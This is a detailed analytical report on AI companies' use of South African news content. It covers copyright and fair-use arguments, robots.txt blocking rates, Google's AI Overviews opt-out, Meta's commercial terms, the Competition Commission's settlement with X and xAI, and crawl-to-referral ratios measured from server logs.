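Anthropic's settlement is weaker support for a training fee than its size suggests, because Anthropic had won on training and paid only after losing on piracy. The deal also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so it does not set a price for news articles that a crawler fetched from an open website.

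### The argument over training

OpenAI and other American developers argue that training is fair use because a model learns patterns and facts from articles without republishing the articles. People also learn to write by reading, and journalists do not pay a fee for absorbing a newspaper's style. The judge in *Bartz* similarly compared training a model to teaching children to write.

Publishers argue that an AI company must copy whole articles before its model can learn from them, and that it does so to build a product that competes for their readers. They contend that a person who reads an article, unlike a model, can't then answer questions about it for millions of others. They also cite licences that AI companies have bought, such as OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer, as evidence that unpaid copying costs them sales.

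Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another San Francisco judge gave this side some support in *Kadrey v Meta*. The judge thought that training on protected works without permission would often be unlawful, because the model could flood the market with competing material. Meta still won because the authors suing it had produced no meaningful evidence of such harm. Evidence of lost readers and lost licence sales is therefore especially important for news publishers.

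The publishers' argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats their words or uses a recent article to answer a question about it. It is weaker for training on an old article that the model never reproduces. But South Africa's current Copyright Act gives AI companies no general defence for transformative use, so the same training copy could infringe copyright there and be lawful in the United States.

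### Whether anyone has sued

No South African news publisher is known to have sued an AI company for copyright infringement. Miggels suggests that many creators cannot afford commercial litigation, which may help explain why South African courts have so rarely considered fair dealing. A small newspaper would also have to pay for technical evidence about what the company copied and where.

A South African publisher could sue in the United States, where treaties protect its work and much of the copying takes place. It would face the fair use defence and American legal costs. If it had not registered its articles there in time, it could not claim statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss.

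A publisher that won in a South African court could ask for damages and an interdict, which is a court order to stop the infringement. Instead of damages, it could choose a "reasonable royalty" based on what a licensee would have paid for that kind of work. This is close to the fee that publishers are asking for, but South Africa has no established market for AI licences, so the judge would have little local evidence for setting the amount.

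## January to September 2026: falling traffic and few blocked crawlers

A publisher can refuse AI crawlers without a court ruling, and at no cost, by adding a few lines to robots.txt. On 1 September 2026, *The Protocol Gap: South Africa* reported that most South African news sites had not done this. The study came from the Journalism Relay Project; the International Fund for Public Interest Media, which gives grants to news organisations; and the Media Leadership Think Tank in Johannesburg, which Markovitz directs.

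### What the researchers counted

The researchers checked 263 news sites for robots.txt files in May 2026. Anyone can repeat the check, because the files are public and kept at a standard address. Davis reports that 74.1% of the sites (about 195) had a file and 30.4% (about 80) explicitly blocked at least one AI crawler.

The other 115 or so had a file that didn't block any AI crawler by name. Many publishing systems create robots.txt automatically, so a site can have one without anybody at the paper having thought about AI. The Eastern Cape weekly's file might contain only this:

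```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /wp-admin/
```

The asterisk applies the rule to every crawler, and the second line disallows the staff login pages. The rule still allows GPTBot to fetch every article.

In December 2025 the blocking rate was 29.7%. If the researchers checked the same sites both times, the increase was two sites. In November 2025 the commission had told AI companies to train publishers to use opt-outs, so by May the training had either barely begun or made little difference.

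The 30.4% is a rough measure of protection. It gives a site that refuses one minor crawler the same weight as a site that refuses them all. It also misses publishers that leave robots.txt alone and pay a filtering service to block crawlers. It is a good measure of how many publishers have publicly refused at least one AI company.

### Why small publishers block less

Large, well-resourced publishers do most of the blocking. Small, community, vernacular and independent outlets make up the majority of the 263 sites and remain "almost entirely exposed", according to Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate*.

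The researchers convincingly attribute the difference partly to money and technical skill. Editing the file takes a few minutes, but somebody has to know it exists, have access to it, and keep up with the names of new crawlers. A newsroom of four people that rents its website from a contractor may have nobody who can do this.

They also point to small publishers' dependence on Google and other platforms for readers, but this only partly explains why few block AI crawlers. Blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, doesn't affect a site's place in Google Search, so a paper that gets nearly all its readers from Google could block it without losing any of them. Dependence on Google is a good reason to hesitate over blocking AI Overviews. If it also stops editors from blocking OpenAI, they probably don't know that the two are separate, which is again a lack of technical knowledge.

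The South African rate can be compared with counts in the Brazilian edition of *The Protocol Gap*, from November 2025, and in Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites*, which covers 50 of the largest publishers and 11 AI crawlers.

| Sites examined | Have robots.txt | Block at least one AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| 263 South African news sites of all sizes | 74.1% | 30.4% |
| Brazilian news sites | 75% | 7.2% |
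| 50 of the world's largest news sites | Not reported | 86% |

Nearly the same share of sites has the file in Brazil as in South Africa, so the difference is in how many of those files include a rule about AI. But the choice of sites could explain some of that difference. A list with more small local outlets would show a lower rate of AI rules even if publishers of the same size behaved alike in both countries.

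The 86% figure comes from 50 very large sites, so it is a poor comparison for South Africa as a whole. A fair comparison would include only the biggest South African groups, whose rate is probably well above 30.4%. Daily Maverick's headline has the same weakness because it compares all 263 sites, including community papers, with top-tier publishers in richer countries that the Reuters Institute studied in 2023.

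### A fifth fewer page views

Leading South African news sites lost about a fifth of their daily page views, on average, between May 2025 and May 2026. A site with that average loss would have had roughly a fifth less advertising space to sell.

At the study's launch, Markovitz said that traffic had "pretty much fallen off a cliff" as AI summaries became more prominent. AI may well have caused the loss, but the study does not establish this, because it compares two months a year apart and so includes the effects of everything else that changed in between. For example, a big story in the first month, or a paywall introduced after it, would also make the second month look worse.

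Publishers may also have lost readers to individual news creators. As many as one in four South Africans get their news from individuals rather than organisations, according to allAfrica's *News Creators Are On the Up*. This could explain part of the fall in traffic, but only if that share grew during the year.

Over the same period, 42 of the 50 largest English-language news sites also lost traffic, with a median drop of 17%, so purely local causes probably explain little of the South African decline. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI summaries from that of the move to individual creators, because both could affect publishers in many countries at once.

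Separate figures for readers who arrive from Google and readers who go straight to the paper's site would be better evidence. If AI Overviews are to blame, visits from Google should have fallen much further than direct visits, and short factual stories should have lost more readers than columns. An average of total page views can't show whether either happened. The fall in traffic explains why publishers are short of money, but it is weak evidence that AI companies owe them money.

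### The choice Google gave publishers

Google uses the pages collected by its crawler, Googlebot, for both ordinary search and AI Overviews. A publisher could not block Googlebot for one use without losing the other. Until the summer of 2026, the Eastern Cape weekly would have had a few imperfect ways to protect its water pump story.

A publisher could start by blocking Google-Extended, which would keep its story out of Gemini. But an AI Overview could still summarise the story, because Google would still have the page for search. *Google AI answers report and opt-out for NZ businesses* (McSaveney, 2026) points out that some sites have blocked Google-Extended believing that this keeps them out of AI Overviews.

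A stronger measure was "nosnippet", an instruction publishers can add to a page's code to stop Google from displaying its text. It kept the text out of AI Overviews but, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* (2026), also removed the extract from ordinary results. A resident searching for the pump would see a headline with no text underneath. The commission's survey suggested that extracts help people decide whether to open a page, so the paper would probably have lost visits by hiding them.

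The paper could also use "noindex", which removes a page from Google Search completely. No AI Overview could then use the story, but nobody would find it through Google either, and few publishers could do without that traffic.

Ompha Tshamano, a programme manager at Markovitz's think tank, described this as a business decision that the structure of the market had forced on publishers. That description is fair, because although publishers could refuse AI Overviews, refusing would have hurt them so much that staying in is poor evidence of consent.

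### The British order of June 2026

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out to end this all-or-nothing choice. In October 2025 it had given Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for a company with entrenched market power even if the company has not broken the law.

The CMA's rules for publishers followed on 3 June 2026, in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must let publishers keep the pages it collects for search out of training and grounding, both in search and in other services such as Gemini. The CMA added fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) after publishers warned that the draft would let Google fine-tune a model on articles it could no longer use for grounding.

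Google must not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for refusing. It must also credit sources clearly in AI answers and give publishers figures on how people engage with their work there.

Many respondents to the CMA wanted separate controls for training, grounding and fine-tuning, partly so that publishers could bargain over each use. Several also wanted to refuse AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The CMA said it had not yet seen a convincing case for controls more detailed than its own.

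The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects publishers to negotiate better deals once they can refuse, and says it may bring forward further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value". Google has nine months, until March 2027, to comply in full.

Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, researchers at Oxford and University College London, had argued before the order that this kind of opt-out would be ineffective. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, they think it neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. (Davies worked at Google until 2022.) There is some support for their view on Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, where Google warns publishers that if they opt out, AI answers will still include other sites' content, which "may appear similar to yours".

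A rival is free to report the facts of the pump story, for example, in its own words. If the weekly opts out and the rival doesn't, Google can summarise the rival's report instead. The opt-out is most useful to publishers whose material is hard to rewrite, such as a columnist's argument.

### Whether South African publishers have the control

On the day of the CMA's order, Google began testing a control with some British sites that lets them stay out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search. The worldwide release that Schwartz reported was complete by 31 August. *The Protocol Gap: South Africa*, published the next day, warned that publishers might have to leave ordinary search to avoid AI Overviews. The warning was reasonable in May, when the researchers checked the sites, but it was out of date by the time the paper was published.

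A publisher can use the control to exclude its site in the Search Console settings. Google says the pages generally drop out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover within a few days. To refuse training, the publisher must also use Google-Extended. Sites are included by default, so a community paper stays in these AI features unless it opts out.

A publisher can also register a folder of its site separately and give it a different setting, for example to withdraw its investigations but leave its sports results in. The British order does not require control over individual pages until March 2027.

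South African publishers have a weaker legal claim to the control than British publishers. Tech Policy Press' *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix* explains that the commission's settlement entitles South African publishers to the content controls that AI companies offer in the European Union. Britain is outside the EU, but the worldwide release gave EU publishers the control too. If the settlement covers Google's search features, Google therefore could not easily withdraw the control from South Africa alone. It could still offer page-level control only in Britain.

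The commission had proposed an opt-out of this kind in February 2025, when Google objected that the proposed changes to its AI products would break AI Overviews. Google has since released such an opt-out and AI Overviews still work, so the objection looks exaggerated, at least for the opt-out. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users when the tests began, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

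A publisher that uses the control may still lose some ordinary search traffic. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, studied results for trending news in which Google displayed its Top Stories panel. The panel appeared inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of those results in the United States and 17.46% in Britain, though NewzDash has not published its sample sizes. Its founder thinks a site that opts out will probably disappear from Top Stories panels inside AI Overviews, but Google hasn't confirmed this. The risk is greater for a news site that relies on Top Stories than for one that readers visit directly.

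At first publishers also had to decide with very little data. Google's report on AI features counted how often a site's links appeared, but not how often anyone clicked them. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google had added clicks by the start of December. A publisher can now see how many readers AI Overviews and AI Mode send, but still can't see how many would have come if Google had shown no summary.

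A publisher could estimate the effect of AI Overviews on its search traffic by excluding one folder of its site from them for two months and leaving a similar folder in. Any difference in traffic between the two folders would be better evidence of the effect than the yearly averages. A small paper might have too few readers for a clear result, but one of the large groups could run the test and share the results.

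### Staying open or blocking

The best reason for a paper to allow AI crawlers is that a chatbot or an AI Overview may link to the pump story, a chance the paper loses if it blocks them all. McSaveney advises most New Zealand businesses to stay in Google's AI features, because a plumber who leaves loses the recommendation to a competitor. He makes an exception for businesses that sell information, since a summary can give away what they charge for. News publishers fall under this exception, although a free community paper may care more about reaching people than about where they read its articles.

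Letting AI crawlers read news sites may also benefit the public. People will ask chatbots about South African politics whether or not newspapers allow crawling, and if reliable publishers block it, the answers may draw on worse sources. This concern is serious, but it is hard to see why publishers should bear the whole cost of addressing it.

Staying in Google's AI features could eventually bring publishers some money. According to McSaveney, the trade publication Digiday reported in September 2026 that Google was paying invited publishers whose work contributed significantly to an AI answer. Google has not explained how it calculates the payments, and one participant's early earnings were reportedly small. A site outside the AI features would presumably earn nothing from them.

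Publishers that block crawlers mostly do so because they get little in return. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at Britain's Telegraph, told the researchers behind Press Gazette's figures that there was "almost no value exchange". Blocking also gives publishers something to bargain with.

Many large publishers treat training and search crawlers differently. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* reports that 39 publishers fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler. This makes sense because only the search crawler is likely to bring readers. Some of these publishers have signed deals with AI companies, so a robots.txt file that allows a crawler can mean that the publisher has sold access.

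Most South African publishers would probably do well to copy the split. Blocking GPTBot reduces their traffic very little, though it may not earn them anything, because the commission found that AI companies had little interest in buying local news. Google does not offer the same split.

Irene Jay Liu of the International Fund for Public Interest Media argued at the launch that publishers should decide on a response as an industry. A joint response would help most with AI Overviews. When a single paper withdraws, Google summarises its rivals' reporting instead, but it would have much less local reporting to use if most South African newsrooms withdrew together.

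Even if refusing a crawler never leads to a licence sale, the refusal may help in court against a claim that the paper gave permission by leaving its site open. Sérgio Spagnuolo of the Journalism Relay Project said it lets a publisher put on record that "I didn't consent to that." A refusal does not prove that the crawler visited the site, or that the company trained on anything it took.

Robots.txt shows only the current rules, so a publisher should save a dated copy whenever it changes them, to show when each rule was in place. A rule added in September 2026 does not affect articles that GPTBot collected in 2024, and OpenAI could cite it as the first sign that the publisher objected.

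## November 2026: the call for licence fees and the deal with X

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers in robots.txt may still give an AI company permission through a contract. On 9 November, Patel reported Sanef's warning that Meta's new commercial terms could let the company train AI on South African news without paying. Meta had postponed those terms about a week earlier, but its existing advertising terms already gave it a similar right over the websites of publishers that advertise.

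### What Meta's new terms said

News/Media Alliance quoted the disputed passages in its letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 22 October.

If the Eastern Cape weekly ran its Facebook page through a business account and posted a link to its water pump story, Meta could collect the paper's whole website and return for updates, because the terms would let it crawl any domain "associated with your products or services". The paper would accept the terms by continuing to use the account. To refuse, it would have to stop using Meta's products for business.

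Meta could also create "test credentials", which the Alliance thinks would let it register its own accounts and read articles open only to registered users. Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab, an American publication about journalism, whether it would use them to get past paywalls.

Meta had deleted the word "train" from the terms, but they still let it use the content to develop and improve its products. The definition of those products includes Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta said it would use the content only for "advertising and business products", a phrase the terms do not define. The law professor James Grimmelmann called the wording "still broad enough to drive a truck through". That seems right, because further training is an ordinary way to improve a product built on an AI model.

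Meta said that the update changed nothing, that the crawling terms were "not about scraping news sites", and that publishers could still block its crawlers in robots.txt. An advertising company has ordinary reasons to crawl its customers' websites, such as checking that an advertisement's link leads to the advertised page. But Meta could easily have limited the permission to such purposes. The Alliance asked Meta to put its assurances into the terms.

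Blocking crawlers with robots.txt would not have solved the problem. According to the Alliance, Meta did not promise in the terms to obey the file, and publishers generally have to allow Meta's advertising crawler for their advertisements to work. The terms do not limit what Meta may do with the pages this crawler collects. If the Eastern Cape weekly paid to promote an article, Meta could still collect the paper's articles, even if the paper had blocked every AI crawler it knew of.

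A South African publisher that accepts these terms could settle the copyright question in Meta's favour. A company needs no copyright exception to copy work with the owner's permission, so it would hardly matter whether training counts as fair dealing or where the servers are. The Alliance gave Meta notice that the Alliance's members did not consent. It is unclear how much such a notice would help a publisher that kept using its account.

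The terms also made publishers responsible for claims others bring against Meta over the content. This could be a particular problem in South Africa, where journalists may keep some of the copyright in their articles. If a newspaper gave Meta rights that belonged to a reporter, and the reporter sued Meta, the newspaper might have to pay.

### How far Meta backed down

Resistance had started abroad. On 27 October, Euronews' *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI* (2026) reported a lawsuit in Norway. Meta agreed the next day to consult the news industry before it introduced the terms. The World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) replied on 29 October with an open letter, which Katz (2026) described in *News Publishers Demand Meta Stop Using Their Content Without Permission*. WAN-IFRA wanted publishers to be able to block Meta from collecting their content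 without losing access to Facebook and Instagram, and to have safeguards they could enforce.

Regulators had also asked Meta for details. By 2 November the company had put off the terms indefinitely, according to *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (Hutchinson, 2026). Three days later, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reported that Meta had said it was "pausing the changes" while it continued talking to the people affected.

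The deadline that had alarmed publishers therefore no longer applied by the time Sanef's warning appeared in the press. The warning was still useful because Meta had not abandoned the terms. On 10 November, Southern (2026) also reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

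This gives some support to Meta's claim that the update changed nothing, at least for publishers that already advertise with it. The new terms would have made more difference to a paper that uses a business account but never buys advertisements. For publishers that do advertise, the pause does not change the main problem.

It also makes one of the commission's 2025 remedies look less generous. Meta agreed to give South African publishers advertising credits. A publisher that spends the credits becomes an advertiser and so presumably lets Meta train on its website, unless Meta has set different terms for the credits. The credits could therefore end up paying for a training licence that nobody negotiated.

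Sanef warned about the lack of payment, while the Alliance asked for control. The Alliance wanted Meta to say which products would use the articles, name its crawlers, and explain how it would respect robots.txt, registration walls and paywalls. It also wanted publishers to be able to opt in to crawling separately from opening a business account.

The Alliance cited a 2024 estimate by Haaris Mateen and colleagues that Meta owed American publishers $1.9 billion a year. That estimate doesn't account for AI, so it is little help in working out a fair fee for training.

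### HoneyLog's argument for counting crawlers

On 16 November TechCentral published an article setting out the argument of a company called HoneyLog that a fair AI licence depends on server-log data showing what AI crawlers take. HoneyLog is probably the company behind Honeylog, a plugin that collects such data from websites, so publishers should treat the article as a supplier's case for its own kind of product. The byline is "Editor", which doesn't settle whether HoneyLog wrote the article or paid for it.

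The plugin works on sites that run on WordPress, a common publishing system. When a visitor requests a public page, the plugin adds the request to a queue on the site. Once a minute, it sends the queued records to Honeylog's servers in batches of up to 100. It also records requests for text files, which should include robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers. A publisher could then check whether a crawler had requested the rules before it took the articles.

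These records differ slightly from a server log. Many sites keep ready-made copies of their pages in a cache, often on servers closer to readers. When a visitor receives one of those copies, WordPress does not run, so the plugin misses the visit. Partly for this reason, its developers offer a different version for WordPress VIP, a hosting service. The plugin would probably give a fuller count for a small paper with simple hosting than for a large publisher with heavy caching.

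HoneyLog's basic point is reasonable, since a publisher that doesn't know what an AI company takes from its site is poorly placed to negotiate a fee for it. A supplier that collects records from many sites could also show whether a company's crawlers visit local or national papers more often, which no publisher could learn from its own log. That would be useful if publishers negotiated as a group.

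Google agreed to its R688-million package after an inquiry that focused on search traffic and advertising revenue. South African publishers have therefore already won money from a technology company without first counting its AI crawlers. This does not show that the amount was fair, and better data might have helped them argue for more.

Log data could also test the commission's finding that AI companies had little interest in deals with South African publishers. If the logs showed that ChatGPT often fetched local articles to answer users' questions, publishers could argue that the companies want the journalism but prefer not to pay for it. If the logs showed few such visits, the finding would be harder for publishers to dispute.

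HoneyLog's argument was advice to publishers on how to prepare for a negotiation, and was separate from the publishers' own demands. Sanef was objecting to Meta's contract terms, and its objection does not depend on whether Meta's crawlers ever visited a South African site. No named South African publisher appears to have used figures from its own logs to support a demand for payment that month.

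### What X and xAI agreed to

Two days after HoneyLog's argument appeared, the commission announced its settlement with X and xAI. Most large companies had accepted their remedies by the final report in November 2025, but the commission imposed remedies on X, as The Star's *South African media get funding package from Google after antitrust probe* (2025) reported. According to Mawson, X and xAI withdrew their appeals after the commission shortened X's commitments and made xAI's duty a voluntary undertaking.

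| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X's support for publishers | Three years | Two years |
| Access to X's programmes for earning money | All of them | Existing ones, and any that X releases in South Africa during the two years |
| xAI's training for publishers | Required | Voluntary, twice a year for two years |
| Payment for journalism | None | None |

The original remedies did not require X or xAI to pay publishers for content, so TechCentral's headline that the two companies "escape a payout" could mislead. X avoided a third year of support, and xAI avoided a binding duty.

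X has six months from the start of the amended remedies to launch its programme. It will hold workshops twice a year on earning revenue, reading audience data and planning posts. A publisher must attend at least one workshop, apply, and meet X's rules and integrity criteria. X will provide premium accounts to publishers that need them, but the publishers will have to pay to keep these accounts after two years.

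If enough publishers want it, X will have the workshops recorded and translated into up to five vernacular languages. This would help small vernacular papers, which often lack technical staff. X will also run digital literacy programmes for adults, children or both.

The training for publishers on AI has two parts, because their work can reach Grok, xAI's chatbot, through their own websites or through their posts on X. xAI will teach publishers how to use robots.txt to refuse crawlers on their websites. Those robots.txt files don't protect posts on X, so X's workshops will cover the separate settings for whether Grok may train on public posts.

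The two halves of the settlement conflict slightly. X's revenue programmes encourage publishers to post more of their work on X, where they depend on X's settings to control how that work is used. A publisher that follows the advice on revenue would be wise to check those settings first.

### Whether it is worth much to publishers

The commission's evidence suggests that few publishers will earn much from the deal. Four publishers had earned a total of $914.25 from X's Creator Revenue Sharing programme, an average of about $229 each. X said it did not track which accounts belonged to news media, so the true total may well be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to pay one reporter's salary.

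Publishers have lost far more readers from X than these payments could make up for. Mawson reports that the commission found a change to X's algorithm had made posts with links less visible. Daily Maverick's referrals from X fell by 76% between 2022 and 2024. Arena Holdings reported a 47% fall for one of its most-followed titles over the same period, and Maroela Media reported a 46% fall. Referrals to an Independent Media vernacular title fell by 55% from March 2022 to 2024.

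According to the commission, X supplied 6.81% of South African news sites' referral traffic in 2023 and 0.51% in 2024. This drop of more than 90% is hard to reconcile with Moneyweb's 43% loss over the same period. The two yearly shares may cover different publishers or come from different methods of counting. The individual publishers' figures are more believable and still show serious losses.

Workshops on using X won't bring those readers back if X continues to make links less visible. This is the best support for the criticism by Arthur Goldstuck, managing director of the research firm World Wide Worx, who thought X had "run rings around" the commission. He saw no win for South African media in the deal and argued that X had persuaded the commission to approve a scheme for training journalists to use X more actively.

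He is right about the money, though a little harsh about the rest. Most South African news sites had not refused any AI crawler by name in May 2026, so basic lessons in robots.txt could help many of them. Publishers also lost little in the settlement, because the original remedies were already weak and a third year of workshops would not have saved a newsroom.

The commission defended the deal as practical help. Its spokesperson, Siyabulela Makunga, said it would help qualifying publishers make money on X and decide how others may use their work. Hodge, who chaired the inquiry, said the deal was significant because it moved from remedies to implementation. The appeals could have gone on much longer, so two years of modest support starting soon may be worth more than three years starting at an unknown date.

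By 23 November the commission was also presenting the agreement as a foundation for collective bargaining, according to The Herald's *Competition Commission defends X media deal* (2026). This claim is harder to accept because the reported terms do not oblige X or xAI to negotiate with publishers, as a group or separately. Training may still help publishers understand what they have to sell.

The settlement also rewarded companies for appealing. The two that appealed got easier remedies, while those that accepted theirs in 2025 kept them. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run training twice a year, which xAI now offers only as a voluntary undertaking. If the commission orders an AI company to pay for news, the company will have good reason to appeal in the hope of an easier remedy.

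Press outlets differed on what the settlement was about. BusinessTech's *Elon Musk’s company reaches a deal with South Africa’s Competition Commission* presented it as a deal on local publishers earning revenue from X, and *How SA publishers stand to benefit from X's new revenue* (Patel, 2026) also emphasised what publishers could gain. These reports are compatible with TechCentral's description of the settlement as an escape, because publishers gained a chance to earn something from their posts but no fee for the use of their articles in AI.

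### What the other AI companies offered

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, unlike Meta, had promised to honour the shared robots.txt rule against AI training. They made the promise on 30 October, the day Meta's terms were originally due to take effect.

Under Meta's terms, a publisher would have given permission for training by keeping a business account. The shared rule lets it refuse without giving up an unrelated service, so it can still offer to sell a licence, though the rule doesn't commit any of the companies to buy one.

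## What server logs can and cannot show

A server log can show that an AI company's crawler copied an article and that the company's services sent few readers to the publisher's site. It can't show what the company did with the copy. Logs therefore help a publisher argue that it deserves a licence fee, but they are of little use in deciding how large the fee should be.

### One line from a log

Many web servers would record GPTBot's night-time visit to the water pump story in roughly this form:

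```
203.0.113.7 - - [12/Nov/2026:02:14:07 +0200] "GET /news/water-pump HTTP/1.1" 200 48211 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; GPTBot/1.4)"
```

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `203.0.113.7` | The visitor's network address |
| `- -` | The identity of a logged-in visitor, usually empty |
| `12/Nov/2026:02:14:07 +0200` | The date and time, two hours ahead of universal time |
| `GET /news/water-pump HTTP/1.1` | A request to fetch the page, and the version of the web's protocol |
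| `200` | The status code, which here means that the server sent the page |
| `48211` | The size of the response in bytes, about 48 kilobytes |
| `"-"` | The referrer, or the page whose link the visitor clicked; crawlers usually leave it empty |
| `Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; GPTBot/1.4)` | The user agent |

A publisher that counted every line in its server log as a copied article would overstate the amount of copying, because the log also records requests the server refused, usually with the status code 403. Elbeyoglu (2026), in *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, analysed figures from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of websites. In November 2026, only 64.3% of AI crawlers' requests got the code 200, which means the request succeeded, and 13% got a 403. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for people who ask ChatGPT questions, failed to get the page more often than it succeeded.

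### From the log to a ratio

A publisher can start by searching the user agents in its server logs for names such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Those names can be false, so it should then check each visit's network address against the companies' published lists and leave out any visit whose address isn't listed.

Next, the publisher discards failed requests and requests for files that aren't articles, such as robots.txt, and sorts the rest into training crawls, search crawls and user-triggered fetches. It has to rely on the purposes that the AI companies declare, because it can't check them from the log.

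Readers are harder to count than crawlers. When someone clicks a link in ChatGPT, the browser may name ChatGPT in the referrer field. OpenAI says ChatGPT also adds a source tag to its links, which the log records as part of the page address. A publisher should count visits with either signal, and count those with both only once.

With both counts, the publisher can work out its crawl-to-referral ratio. Cloudflare publishes the best-known version. *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, by Belson and Rhea, explains that Cloudflare adds together requests from all of a company's crawlers, counts only requests for web pages, and identifies referrals only by the referrer field. Cloudflare's newer product for individual sites uses the tags instead, and Microsoft offers a third version. PPC Land warns that figures from different versions can't be compared.

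### 64 to one in New Zealand

Few small publishers have released their own numbers, but Newswire's *What AI bots did on a New Zealand news site* (2026) does. Using a WordPress plugin that checks network addresses, the site logged 12,396 requests from 11 AI crawlers between 16 and 27 September 2026. AI assistants sent it 194 visits in the same 11 days, or about one visit for every 64 crawler requests.

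The ratio is much lower for any single kind of crawling:

| Kind of crawling | Requests | Requests for each of the 194 visits |
|---|---|---|
| User-triggered fetches | 5,449 | 28 |
| Search indexing | 4,965 | 26 |
| Training crawls | 1,982 | 10 |
| All | 12,396 | 64 |

Training crawlers made 16% of requests, the smallest share of any group. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, made 36 requests, while ChatGPT sent 96 readers. In a negotiation over training, OpenAI could point out that it sent Newswire more readers than GPTBot took pages. Newswire could answer that all of OpenAI's crawlers made 4,090 requests, or 43 for each reader. Both calculations would be correct, so a publisher should say which crawlers it has counted.

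The companies also differ enormously:

| Company | Requests | Visits sent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3,397 | None counted | No ratio |
| OpenAI | 4,090 | 96 | 43 to 1 |
| Anthropic | 2,743 | 5 | 549 to 1 |
| Amazon | 1,642 | None counted | No ratio |
| Perplexity | 213 | 16 | 13 to 1 |
| Google | 118 | 67 | 1.8 to 1 |

Google's low ratio is misleading. Gemini seems to find pages through Google's ordinary search index, and Newswire's count leaves out Googlebot, the crawler that builds that index. The count includes only one Google crawler, a minor one called GoogleOther.

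A publisher should count only requests for articles, because other requests can inflate the ratio. About 78% of Apple's requests were for files such as feeds, robots.txt and the sitemap, which lists a site's pages. Removing these roughly 2,650 requests lowers the overall ratio from 64 to about 50.

Anthropic's ratio of 549 is based on five readers, and three more clicks would have lowered it to 343. Eleven days of data from one small site are a weak basis for conclusions about Anthropic, but the total of 194 visits is large enough to show that the imbalance was real.

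Newswire also found that ClaudeBot, which Anthropic describes as a training crawler, fetched 50 of the 70 articles published from 20 September, typically within four hours. That is surprisingly fast for training data, which may not reach a finished model for months. A publisher might reasonably ask whether Anthropic also uses the pages for something else, but the speed doesn't prove that it does.

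### Larger measurements and who makes them

DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counted 17.7 billion requests from AI agents, including crawlers, between April and June, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Meta made 9.1 billion of these requests and sent almost no visitors back. ChatGPT-User made 6% fewer requests than before, while ChatGPT sent 17% more readers.

DataDome sells software that identifies and blocks bots, so it gains customers when companies worry about them. Its figures come from more than 400 enterprises, which may attract a different mix of crawlers than a newspaper does. Meta's training crawler alone made about 30% of the requests that DataDome counted. Elbeyoglu reports that it made 12.5% of AI-crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in July. The gap is partly because Cloudflare includes Googlebot in its total. Even so, a South African publisher shouldn't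 assume that Meta makes half of the AI requests on its site.

Cloudflare also has an interest in the subject, since it sells tools for blocking crawlers and has programmes through which AI companies can pay publishers. Lee and Payne, in *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, recommend the company's new dashboard to publishers who want to enter business conversations "with the facts on their side". Elbeyoglu, who compiled the monthly ratios below from Cloudflare's data, runs SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools.

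| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,512 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 1,493 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 486 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 35 | 37 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

Google and Microsoft have steady ratios because their search engines send many readers. The other three companies' ratios changed for different reasons. Anthropic's fell about a hundredfold while ClaudeBot's share of crawling stayed the same, so either Claude sent far more readers or more of its visits began to carry a referrer. Perplexity crawled much more and sent fewer visits that Cloudflare could recognise. The rise in OpenAI's ratio since July is at least partly a measurement error, because ChatGPT's links largely stopped carrying a referrer in October.

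These ratios cover every kind of website. News sites had much lower ones in the first week of August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025):

| Company | All sites | News and publications |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly 50,000 | 2,500 |
| OpenAI | 887 | 152 |
| Perplexity | 118 | 32.7 |

The ratios are out of date, but the gap between news sites and all sites probably isn't due to chance. News sites publish things that people ask chatbots about and then want to read in full. A South African editor who quotes Anthropic's ratio for all sites may overstate the imbalance on a news site many times over.

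Individual sites vary even more. The marketing company WordStream recorded 4.45 million AI requests in six months and a ratio of 201 to one. PPC Land reported that PatronView, a database of donors to American museums, measured a ratio of 35,000 to one for an Anthropic search crawler. PatronView has 1.5 million pages, so a crawler can make many requests there without finding much that its users want to read.

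Measurements also differ on how much AI traffic comes from training crawls. Training made up 16% of AI requests on Newswire and 41.5% on Cloudflare's network in November. The security company HUMAN puts training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, Fortune (2026) reports. Some of the difference comes from classification, since Cloudflare puts crawlers that serve several purposes, such as Googlebot, in a separate category. A publisher has to check its own log to find out whether AI companies mainly use its site for training or for answers.

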